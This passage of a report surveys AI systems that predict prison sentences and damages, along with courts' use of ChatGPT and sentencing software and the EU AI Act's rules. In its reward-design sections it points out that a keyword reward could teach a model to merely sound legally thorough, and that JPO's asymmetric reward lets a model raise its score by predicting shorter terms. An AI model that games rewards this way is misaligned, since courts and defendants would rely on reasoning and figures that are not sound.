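Here "correct" is 1 if the final amount matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and "format" measures whether the answer follows the required layout. The second stage added a term for legal content:

reward = correct + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × law

The "law" term is the share of keywords from a fixed list that appear in the answer. For traffic accidents, the list covers liability, insurance and the compensation calculation. The formula counts only whether the keywords appear, so "insurance is irrelevant here" scores as high as a correct use of the insurance limit. The reward could therefore teach a model to sound as if it had followed the legal steps.

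| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 18.78% |
| Reward for amount and format | 50.75% |
| Reward for amount, format and keywords | 57.36% |
| Two stages, with keywords in the second | 60.65% |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from the plain reward for amount and format. The keywords added 6.6 points, so they affected more than the wording. Writing "insurance" may prompt the model to apply the insurance limit, but the keywords could also help for another reason. Rewarding an equal number of irrelevant words would be a useful comparison.

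Training on all three types of claim together helped about as much as the keywords and the two stages combined. The results in the table come from training on each type separately. A model trained on all three with only the plain reward reached 60.06% accuracy, and adding the keywords and stages raised this to 64.85%.

Four law students also rated answers to 40 traffic questions for completeness, coverage of the legal elements, and conciseness. LexPam averaged 4.70 out of 5 and the full DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.33, and almost all of the difference came from conciseness. DISC-LawLLM averaged 4.13 although it got only 18% of the traffic questions right, so an answer can evidently look complete to a law student even when the amount is wrong.

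### Partial credit for a close prison term

LexPam gets no credit for an amount that is slightly wrong. This makes little sense for prison terms, so *JPO*, from August 2026, uses a reward that falls gradually as the error grows:

reward = exp(−3 × |predicted term − court's term| / court's term)

In one example, a man pushed a neighbour during an argument about drainage pipes and broke the neighbour's leg. The court sentenced him to 12 months and the model predicted 10, which scored 0.61. A prediction of 18 months would have scored 0.22, and one of 24 months 0.05.

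The reward formula penalizes predictions that are too long more than those that are too short. When the court gives 12 months, the reward is 0.22 for predicting 6 months and 0.05 for predicting 24. A model that is unsure can therefore raise its expected reward by choosing a shorter term. If sentences of 6 and 24 months are equally likely, the average reward is 0.55 for answering 6 and 0.50 for answering 24.

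This reward is one part of the training process. The researchers first fine-tuned their models on 239,515 cases, each with an explanation that moves from the facts to the statute, the charge and the sentence. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the explanations after seeing the real judgments. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 9,691 cases, rewarding the right outcome and complete, consistent reasoning.

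The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on judgments from 2024 to 2026. The last column converts each score into an error on a seven-month sentence, assuming the same relative error in every case.

| Training | Sentence score | Error on a seven-month sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 5.1 months |
| Fine-tuning | 0.391 | 2.2 months |
| Fine-tuning and rewards for outcome only | 0.454 | 1.8 months |
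| Full JPO | 0.536 | 1.5 months |

Fine-tuning again accounts for most of the improvement. The fully trained model also beats GPT-5.2, which scored 0.489 without training for the task. Running the small model costs about $0.16 per thousand cases, compared with $9.70 for GPT-5.2, not counting the cost of training.

None of JPO's comparisons replaces the gradual reward with an all-or-nothing one, so the gradual reward's contribution is unknown. The researchers also scored the final predictions with the reward formula. To check whether this gave JPO an unfair advantage, they changed the formula's multiplier from 3 to values between 1 and 5, and JPO stayed ahead each time. But every version still measured relative error. The average error in months would be a more independent test.

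JPO also rewards prison terms that are close to the training-data average for the charge. Without this part of the reward, the sentence score falls to 0.497. Staying close to the average helps in ordinary cases, but it could make the model less accurate when a crime deserves an unusually long or short sentence.

The trained models also respond to changes in the facts. Legal experts changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the grade of injury or the amount of money. A 7-billion-parameter JPO model changed its statute, charge or sentence in the right direction in 83% of cases, compared with 61% after fine-tuning alone. Its sentence score fell from 0.551 to 0.351 on cases with several defendants, which its training data excluded.

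### Looking up thresholds and earlier cases

A model cannot learn from sentencing practice that Hunan treats a fraud of RMB 50,000 as "huge" if its training data never reveal this. MSR², a system that Chen, Li and colleagues published in February 2026, learns when and where to search for missing information. Besides statutes, it can search about 1,200 legal books, 10.7 million criminal judgments and 200 local sentencing guidelines.

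In Deng's case, MSR² found the Hunan guideline, placed the fraud in the three-to-ten-year range, and gave a sentence of three years, the same as the court's. PLJP, an older system that searches mainly statutes and earlier cases, missed the local threshold and suggested one to two years.

MSR² is based on Qwen3-8B. Its training reward depended 80% on whether the prison term fell into the right interval and 20% on how a larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded its list of sentencing factors. The table compares MSR² with other systems on the CJO22 cases, with macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

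| System | Correct interval | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with retrieval | 29.0% | 21.0 |
| Simple classifier based on word frequencies | 33.2% | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, direct answer | 37.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 37.6% | 19.9 |
| MSR² | 44.3% | 28.1 |

An untrained model with access to the documents did worse than a program that only looks at word frequencies, so access alone isn't enough. Fine-tuning improved accuracy but not macro-F1, which suggests that the model mostly learned to predict common prison terms. MSR² is the most accurate system by a clear margin, but its macro-F1 is less than a point higher than that of a much larger model without access to the documents.

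After 140 training steps, the full MSR² system placed 38.4% of terms in the correct interval, compared with 35.1% for a version that could search only statutes and 36.2% for one without the grade for sentencing factors. Broader search therefore added 3.3 points at that stage, and the grade added 2.2. The finished system reached 44.3%, so their contributions to it may differ.

### Turning past cases into rules

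Another approach extracts rules from decided cases before the model is given a new one. In *RLJP* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a language model analysed cases that fell under the same article and received the same prison term. It then wrote their common features as a rule in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "if a person did A and B but not C, then this article and this prison term apply".

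The researchers then tested each rule on similar cases with different outcomes and had a model revise the rule after mistakes. To predict the sentence in a new case, a small classifier called BERT lists the ten most likely outcomes, and a language model checks each one against its rule.

On CAIL2018, the complete system placed 54.7% of prison terms in the right class. Accuracy fell to 39.7% with the unrevised rules and 28.1% with no rules. BERT alone got 40.0%, so the system outperformed it only with the revised rules. Without BERT's shortlist, the system's accuracy was 17.5%.

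On CAIL2018, Zhang and colleagues' system was more accurate than BERT by 14.7 percentage points on prison terms and 6.9 on charges. The gain on charges was smaller partly because BERT already got 89% of them right. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as smaller on prison terms than on statutes and charges, which these results don't clearly support. Prison terms remain the hardest of the three to predict, and in the longest 5% of cases the system got only 35.1% of them right.

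### Using a solver to check the law

A logic solver is a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4M, a system that combines a logic solver with several language models. One model acts as the prosecutor and another as the defence lawyer, and each extracts facts from the case and suggests statutes. Another model translates their arguments into formal conditions, and the solver rejects any statute whose conditions aren't met. If the arguments contradict each other, the solver identifies the conflicting statements and the models revise them. A final model writes the judgment and chooses the sentence.

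In one example, a repeat offender named Gong sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets of another drug for 1,000 yuan. The solver checked the sentencing ranges from the most severe down. It rejected the ranges for large and medium quantities, then the one for small quantities with serious circumstances, and settled on a maximum of three years. Although this was the right range, the final model predicted a sentence of two years, ten months longer than the court's sentence of one year and two months.

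On Chinese criminal cases, L4M's prison terms differed from the court's by 17.3 months on average. The average error was 24.7 months for GPT-4o, one of the models in L4M, when used alone, and 25.3 months for L4M without the solver. The solver therefore seems essential to the improvement. But Claude Sonnet 4, used alone, did slightly better than the full L4M system, with an average error of 16.0 months.

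When the researchers supplied the correct statutes, L4M's error fell to 12.1 months, the lowest of any system they tested. So choosing the wrong law explains about five months of the original error. Most of the rest must come from misreading the facts or from choosing a term within the range.

The same team's LexGuard, from May 2026, uses a similar design with GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues report its root mean square error in months.

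| System | System chooses statutes | Correct statutes supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.84 | 22.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.54 | 13.87 |
| LexGuard, using GPT-5.2 | 12.72 | 9.98 |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 reduced the error by 18.3 months, and adding LexGuard's agents and solver reduced it by another 1.8. LexGuard helped more on a second dataset that includes cases with several defendants, reducing the error from 28.48 months to 23.04. It uses about ten model calls, takes 107 seconds and costs eight cents per case.

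The researchers tested LexGuard's individual parts only on choosing statutes, so the solver's separate effect on prison terms is unknown. Without the solver, LexGuard chose statutes less accurately than GPT-5.2 did alone. The extra agents apparently suggest many wrong statutes, which the solver then removes.

### Errors that a calculator can and can't fix

For compensation, ordinary code can do some of the same checking. *LegalReasoner* splits a claim into separate items, compares each with the law, and uses Python scripts to apply formulas and legal limits. In its main result, it agreed with Hong Kong court decisions 80.27% of the time, compared with 72.37% for a fine-tuned model of the same size. That figure only measures whether the system correctly predicted if the court would support or reject the claim. A predicted fine counts as correct if it has the right order of magnitude, so these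 results don't show whether the scripts make amounts more accurate.

In the earlier example, a driver was 70% liable for a loss of 200,000 yuan, so the correct award was 140,000 yuan. Suppose the loss consists of 60,000 yuan in medical costs and 140,000 yuan in lost income, and a model passes the figures to a script that adds the losses and multiplies the total by the driver's share.

| Problem | Script's answer | Does the script fix it? |
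|---|---|---|
| The model would have multiplied wrongly | 140,000 | Yes |
| The model leaves out lost income | 42,000 | No |
| The model sets the driver's share at 50% | 100,000 | No |
| A legal limit of 120,000 applies | 140,000 | Only if someone has programmed the limit |

Retrieval could help with the legal limit, but it wouldn't reveal that the model had overlooked the lost income. To catch that omission, the system has to compare its list of losses with the case documents. The driver's share is a matter of judgment, so neither better arithmetic nor a more complete set of laws can settle it.

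Scripts can catch some wrong inputs by checking whether the result is possible. In the earlier LexNum example, a one-line comparison would have rejected a legal model's calculation that a driver who was 70% responsible owed more than the entire loss. The same check would not reject 42,000 or 100,000 yuan in this example, because both are plausible awards for a loss of 200,000.

### Teaching models the size of numbers

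Ordinary training treats all wrong digits alike, a flaw that Zausinger and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues address with distance-based penalties. Their results on maths questions and clock faces don't show whether such penalties would improve calculations of prison terms or damages. A penalty based on the distance between single digits could also fail to reflect which errors matter in a sum of money.

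Suppose the correct award is €10,000. One model has a 10% chance of writing 5 instead of 0 as the second digit, which would give €15,000, an error of €5,000. Another has a 10% chance of writing 5 instead of 1 as the first digit, which would give €50,000, an error of €40,000. If the penalty is the probability of a wrong digit times its distance from the correct one, the first model gets 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the second gets 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the second model gets the smaller penalty even though its error is eight times as large.

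JPO avoids this by comparing complete prison terms, and its results come from real cases. NumLJP also improved predictions on legal data. But representing numbers better can't make up for missing information about a claim. ModernBERT, which outputs an amount directly, still did slightly worse than CatBoost on human rights awards.

A system could also learn to predict several quantiles instead of one figure. The 90% quantile, for example, is an amount that nine in ten awards should not exceed. For a chosen quantile q, training uses this loss:

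loss = q × (award − prediction) if the prediction is too low
loss = (1 − q) × (prediction − award) if it is too high

With q = 0.9, a prediction that is €10,000 too low adds 9,000 to the loss, and one that is €10,000 too high adds 1,000. Training therefore raises the prediction until about 90% of awards fall below it. Together, the 10% and 90% quantiles would show a judge or claimant how uncertain the forecast is. JPO, MSR² and LexGuard give a single prison term instead.

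Awards of zero could have a model of their own. A two-stage system first estimates the probability of no award, then predicts the amount on the assumption that there is one. If the probability of zero is z and below one half, the single prediction with the lowest expected absolute error is this quantile of the positive awards:

q = (0.5 − z) / (1 − z)

The European Court of Human Rights awarded nothing in about a third of the test cases. With z = 1/3, the formula gives q = 0.25, so the best single guess is an amount that three-quarters of the positive awards exceed. If z is above one half, the best guess is zero. This helps explain how CatBoost could have the lowest average error while underestimating many of the positive awards.

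The first stage of a two-stage system would still need to identify which cases are likely to end in a zero award. Without the applicants' claims and the Court's reasoning about compensation, it could learn how common zero awards are but might struggle to predict which cases will receive them.

### Catching a wrong sentence in a judgment

A court could also use these tools to check a sentence a judge has already chosen. The easiest error to catch is a term outside the legal range. L4M's solver can test for this, but it would accept both the 14 months Gong received and the 24 months the model proposed. OpenAI's o4-mini gave a term within the range set by the statutes it chose in 94% of cases, yet its terms differed from the court's by 28.6 months on average.

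The check can also fail if the system chooses the wrong statute. In the LexGuard tests, 64% of DeepSeek V3's answers passed the legal check when the model chose the statutes, and 93% passed when the researchers supplied them. A tool that made the same mistakes when reviewing a judge's work could flag a lawful sentence.

An unusual sentence within the range is harder to judge. JPO's measure of how typical a prison term is for the charge had a rank correlation of 0.64 with three experts' ratings of the model's sentencing reasoning. The measure is a reasonable first filter, but it can flag an unusual sentence that the facts of the crime justify. A language model could instead examine the reasons given for the sentence. In the MSR² study, Qwen3-32B's grades for lists of sentencing factors had a correlation of 0.59 with experts' grades, close to the 0.64 correlation among the experts. The correlation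 for GPT-4o's grades was 0.32. Both studies used reasoning written by language models, so the results may not apply to judgments written by courts.

*LegalReasoner* trains its error checker partly by measuring how often a line of reasoning leads to the court's decision. This treats the court's decision as correct, so the checker may learn to approve mistakes that courts commonly make. Judgments that a higher court later corrected would be better training data for catching such mistakes.

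Even an accurate review tool would raise many false alarms if wrong sentences were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 judgments contain a wrong sentence, and the tool flags 90% of those and 5% of the other 980. It would correctly flag 18 judgments and wrongly flag 49. Someone would have to read all 67 to find the 18, and the tool would miss the other two.

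## Use in courts and claims decisions: reported cases, risks and rules

Judges in Peru and the Netherlands have put figures from ChatGPT into judgments, and Malaysian courts have used sentencing software since 2020. The courts disclosed the tool in these cases, and there may be many others in which they did not. After the Dutch ruling, a court spokesperson said that judges might have used ChatGPT before without saying so, according to the law firm CMS's case summary, *Dutch lower court uses GenAI in a ruling* (2025).

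### A child support calculation in Peru

In March 2023 a civil court in the south of Lima decided an appeal over child support for a one-year-old girl. Her father objected to paying 20% of his income and offered 6.4%. The judge put the girl's needs at 1,000 soles a month and used ChatGPT to help divide that sum between the parents in proportion to their incomes (Juzgado Civil Transitorio de San Juan de Miraflores, *Sentencia de segunda instancia*, 2023).

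The father earned 3,659.62 soles after deductions. Nobody had proved what the mother earned, so the judge assumed that she could earn the minimum wage of 1,025 soles. The judgment then sets out the father's share:

3,659.62 / (3,659.62 + 1,025) × 100 = 78.10%

The correct result is 78.12%, so the father's contribution should have been 781.20 soles instead of 781. It is unclear whether ChatGPT did the division or only suggested the method. The error of 0.20 soles a month did not affect the outcome. The judge noted that 781 soles was 21.34% of the father's income, close to the 20% that the first court had ordered, and upheld the order.

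The judge's estimates had a much larger effect. If the judge had used the 1,324 soles of expenses that the mother listed without proof, the father's share would have been about 1,034 soles, or 28% of his income. If she could have earned twice the minimum wage, his share of the 1,000 soles would have been about 641, or 17.5% of his income, which is less than the first court ordered. But the judge stated every input in the judgment, so the father's lawyer could check and dispute each one.

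### Solar panels in the Netherlands

In June 2024 a cantonal judge in Gelderland heard a claim from a homeowner whose neighbour had added a floor to his house. The claimant said the shade had made his solar panels 77% less profitable. The judge estimated, "partly on the basis of ChatGPT", that panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years (Jacobs, *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT as information source for verdict*), and used 27.5 years. The judge also relied partly on ChatGPT for the price of electricity and for a finding that some damaged insulation could not be reused (van Duin and Rietveld, 2025, *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter*).

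The 27.5-year lifespan is the middle of a range that a chatbot helped to supply, not a measured value. Jacobs reports that expert estimates run from 25 to 40 years. In the year of the ruling, a panel from 2009 would have 12.5 years left if it lasted 27.5 years, and 25 years left if it lasted 40. The longer lifespan would therefore double the claimant's future loss, assuming the same electricity price and amount of shade.

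A court spokesperson told reporters that ChatGPT was one source among several and not the deciding factor in dismissing the case. The ruling doesn't identify the version of ChatGPT or the prompts. CMS listed no appeal as of February 2025. Van Duin and Rietveld add that the ruling names no other source that the judge used to check the answers, and that ChatGPT could not search the internet at the time.

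Some Dutch commentators compared the judge to one who looks something up on Google, which they consider acceptable if the parties can respond. Van Duin and Rietveld reject the comparison because a search leads to a page that the parties can read and criticise, whereas a chatbot's answer has no original source, so the parties would be responding to an arbitrary amount. Current chatbots can search and give links, which weakens this objection somewhat, but then the evidence is the linked page, and the judge could cite that instead.

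Another Dutch court was stricter with a company that submitted a ChatGPT analysis of a business plan's faults to try to avoid paying for the plan, according to VATupdate's *Judge dismisses ChatGPT analysis as evidence of breach of contract* (2026). The judge disregarded the analysis because the company's lawyer had not provided the prompt or explained the temperature setting, and had given ChatGPT an incomplete draft of the plan. The missing prompt would have been a problem for the solar panel estimates too.

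### Sentencing software in Malaysia

The Malaysian tool predates ChatGPT and does not appear to be a language model. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026), a judge enters details such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the quantity of any drugs. An algorithm then recommends a sentence based on those given in comparable past cases from Sabah and Sarawak, the two states on Borneo where the software was first used. GovInsider reports in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing with the help of AI* that the courts began with drug possession in Sabah and sexual offences in Sarawak because they had the most data on these crimes.

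The table shows four cases in which both the recommendation and the sentence are public.

| Case | Recommended | Imposed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine, 2020 | 10 months | 12 months | High Court reduced the sentence |
| Second case before the same magistrate, same day | 9 months | 9 months | None reported |
| Voluntarily causing hurt, 2021 | Fine of RM800–1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | None reported |
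| Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine, 2025 ruling | 10 months | 10 months | High Court upheld the sentence |

The second case comes from SoyaCincau (2020), a Malaysian technology news site, and the others from the Oxford Institute. These cases show that judges don't automatically accept the recommendation. BusinessLive's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) reports that judges had followed it in a third of cases.

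The two methamphetamine recommendations are the same, although one offender had seven times as much of the drug as the other. Other details, such as earlier convictions, may explain this. A defendant who wanted to argue that 10 months was too long would need to know how the algorithm had weighed those details.

The appeals did not settle whether the software's figures were sound. In the 2020 case, the defence lawyer, Hamid Ismail, argued that using the software breached the constitutional rights to liberty and equal treatment. The High Court shortened the sentence without explaining why. In the later case, the offender argued that the recommended 10 months was excessive, and the High Court said that the magistrate had considered everything relevant and applied the right principles. Ismail told BusinessLive that many lawyers would not challenge a recommendation.

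Some of the inputs, such as occupation and marital status, are also questionable. Researchers alter personal details like these to test language models for unfair bias. If courts in Sabah used to give married offenders shorter terms, an algorithm built on their sentences could continue the practice through recommendations that appear neutral.

### One region's sentences as a national guide

In July 2021 Malaysia's Federal Court announced that courts on the peninsula would begin using the software too, with recommendations still based on cases from Sabah and Sarawak. The courts in Kuala Lumpur used it for 20 types of crime. The Bar Council, which represents lawyers, complained that it had been given no guidelines and no chance to collect comments from criminal lawyers.

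Suppose courts in Sabah and Sarawak had been giving sentences two months longer than peninsular courts for the same drug offence. If peninsular judges followed the software's higher figure in a third of 3,000 cases, 1,000 people would each serve two extra months. If the courts later added these sentences to the software's data, the higher figure would seem better supported.

A general chatbot could spread an error even further, since judges in many countries use the same few models. A wrong solar panel lifespan in one judgment affects two neighbours, but the chatbot could give the same wrong figure to every court that asks.

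### A chatbot's phrase in an Argentine judgment

In June 2025 a criminal judge in the Argentine province of Chubut sentenced a man to two years and six months in prison for robbery. When the man appealed, the appeal judges noticed a stray line in the ruling, just before the section on the evidence, describing that section as ready "to copy and paste". They concluded that the sentencing judge had used a generative AI assistant (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025).

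Nothing in that line suggests that a chatbot chose the prison term. The defence had first called the term too long but said at the appeal hearing that it was not disproportionate. The appeal judges nevertheless annulled the judgment on their own initiative and ordered a new trial. They accepted that the judgment appeared to give reasons, but said they could not properly verify how the judge had reached them.

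The province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed this decision on 13 March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that judges must give logical and verifiable reasons but don't have to document the tools they used to reach them. A judge's deliberation is secret, including any use of a textbook or chatbot, and a judgment is void only if the defendant suffered real harm or lost a constitutional guarantee. The court sent the case back to a new panel of appeal judges to decide the man's original complaints.

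This rule works well when the reasons determine the number. Anyone can find the mistake in the Peruvian calculation without knowing what ChatGPT wrote. But the reasons for a prison term seldom lead to one figure. A judge can cite the damage and the defendant's record and impose 30 months, and no reader could tell from those reasons why the term was not 24 or 36. If a chatbot had proposed the 30 months, the judgment could read the same. For discretionary figures, the defendant therefore has a greater need to know about the tool than the Chubut ruling allows.

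According to Van Duin and Rietveld, some legal scholars argue that judges who use AI should have a stricter duty to give reasons, to protect the right to a fair trial. For a sentence or an award for suffering, this duty could require the judge to state what the tool suggested and why the judge accepted or changed it.

### The pull of a suggested figure on a judge

A judge can depart from a recommendation and still be influenced by it. The magistrate who imposed 12 months after the software recommended 10 might have imposed 6 or 18 without seeing the recommendation. The four Malaysian cases don't show whether the software influenced the sentences, because nobody recorded what the judges had in mind before they saw its recommendations.

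In the dice experiment, junior lawyers' sentences moved by 42% of the gap between the anchors, which gives a rough idea of how much a model's error could change a judge's sentence. Gemini 3 Pro's typical error would turn a 12-month sentence into about 9.5 or 15 months. If a judge responded as the lawyers did, seeing 15 months instead of 9.5 would add about 2.3 months to the sentence.

A judge who distrusts software might give the figure in a real recommendation less weight than the lawyers gave a prosecutor's demand, while one who has found the software reliable might give it more. Van Duin and Rietveld warn of this second possibility, known as automation bias, in which people trust a system's results too much because earlier results were satisfactory. They also suggest that a systematic analysis by AI could counteract anchors that judges pick up elsewhere. That seems more plausible for a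 summary of the evidence than for a proposed number, which is itself a potential anchor.

Courts could reduce the risk by having judges write down a provisional sentence before the software displays its recommendation. To measure how much the order matters, they could have the software show its recommendation first in a randomly chosen half of cases, then compare the final sentences in the two halves.

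### Estimates for people without a lawyer

The case for these tools starts from the fact that judges make mistakes and disagree with one another, as the widely varying sentences of the retired Israeli judges showed. Supporters of AI sentencing expect it to make punishment more consistent, although little is known about the views of the people who work with it, according to the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025). Simon Chesterman of AI Singapore, a government programme, told BusinessLive that judges should not hand their discretion to "an opaque algorithm", but even he accepted that machines might properly take over many decisions.

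Cost is a stronger argument in small civil claims, where a lawyer's fee can exceed the amount in dispute. In Singapore, an AI system for the Small Claims Tribunals guides people through the process and identifies the documents they need, according to the Stimson Center's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems*. Van Duin and Rietveld describe Dutch online tools that ask detailed questions about a dismissal and then assess the employee's legal position. The Dutch tools follow fixed rules, so they give the same answer to the same facts, but they can handle only the situations their designers foresaw.

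The Frankfurt district court has tested software called FraUKe on large numbers of similar claims by airline passengers. The software reads the details of each case and assembles standard passages into a draft judgment, which the judge can edit. These claims suit automation because EU law fixes the compensation for a cancelled or badly delayed flight, mainly by distance. A wrong amount is easy to spot, and a judge still signs the decision.

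Someone who asks a chatbot what their claim is worth has no such check. Suppose a tribunal would award a British employee £15,000 for injury to feelings caused by discrimination, and the employer offers £5,000. If a chatbot estimates £10,000, the employee might hold out for that amount and settle for £5,000 less than the tribunal would have awarded. That is a large error, but without the estimate the employee might have accepted the employer's £5,000.

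A chatbot that estimated £4,000 would harm the employee, who would probably accept the offer, and no judge would see the mistake. An estimate is more useful if it gives a range and its legal basis. A tool could show the employee the tribunals' published bands, which place £15,000 in the middle band and £5,000 in the lowest. The employee could then ask an advice service which band fits, which is a much narrower question than what the whole claim is worth.

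### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists most of the uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. They also include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and those that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The list does not mention valuing injury claims after an accident, so software that insurers use for that purpose seems to fall outside these categories.

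The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

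Article 15 of the Act will require high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and providers will have to declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Act sets no maximum error in months or euros, and providers could choose a metric that makes their tool look more accurate. For example, if a tool predicted two years for every one-year sentence, its provider could truthfully declare a score of 87.8 out of 100 on LawBench's scale and leave out the value similarity of 0.50.

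Technical standards may narrow that choice. The postponement gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish them, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). A standard could, for example, require providers to report errors separately for short and long prison sentences.

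Under Article 14, providers will also have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. In principle, this addresses anchoring, but a warning may not help much, since the lawyers in the dice experiment were influenced by a demand that most of them called irrelevant.

It is less clear how the Act treats a judge who uses a general chatbot to look up how long a solar panel lasts, because the high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose and developers offer general chatbots for almost any task. A duty that already applies more broadly requires organisations that provide or use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. According to Data Protection Report, this requirement remains in place after small changes.

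### Guidance for judges

In their own guidance, courts mostly tell judges to check what AI produces. Chubut's highest court approved its *Directivas para el Uso Ético y Responsable de Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (2025) before the robbery case reached it, and they bind everyone who works for the province's courts. In its 2026 ruling, the court said the main duties are effective human control, critical review of the output and protection of sensitive data. A judge who breaks these rules may have failed in an official duty, but the judgment remains valid unless the breach caused real harm.

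The Dutch judiciary published an AI strategy in 2025 that calls for human control, transparency and ethical safeguards. Guidance for judges in England and Wales from December 2023, which van Duin and Rietveld quote, warns that AI tools are a poor way to find new information that the user cannot verify, though generative AI may be useful as a secondary tool. The warning covers the Gelderland judge's question about solar panels, because the answer was new information and the ruling gives no sign that anyone verified it.

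Malaysia had no AI-specific rules for criminal proceedings as of July 2026, although the government was preparing a general AI law. The Oxford Institute reports that the Malaysian Bar told lawyers in a July 2025 circular not to use generative AI to predict case outcomes. Judges can rely on a recommendation from sentencing software, but a defence lawyer who follows the circular can't ask a chatbot whether that recommendation looks too high.

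None of these rules, as courts and commentators describe them, sets a numerical standard of accuracy, such as a maximum average error for a tool that recommends prison terms or a limit on how often it may suggest a term outside the legal range. A judge can review a figure carefully, as the guidance requires, without learning how often the tool has been wrong in similar cases.
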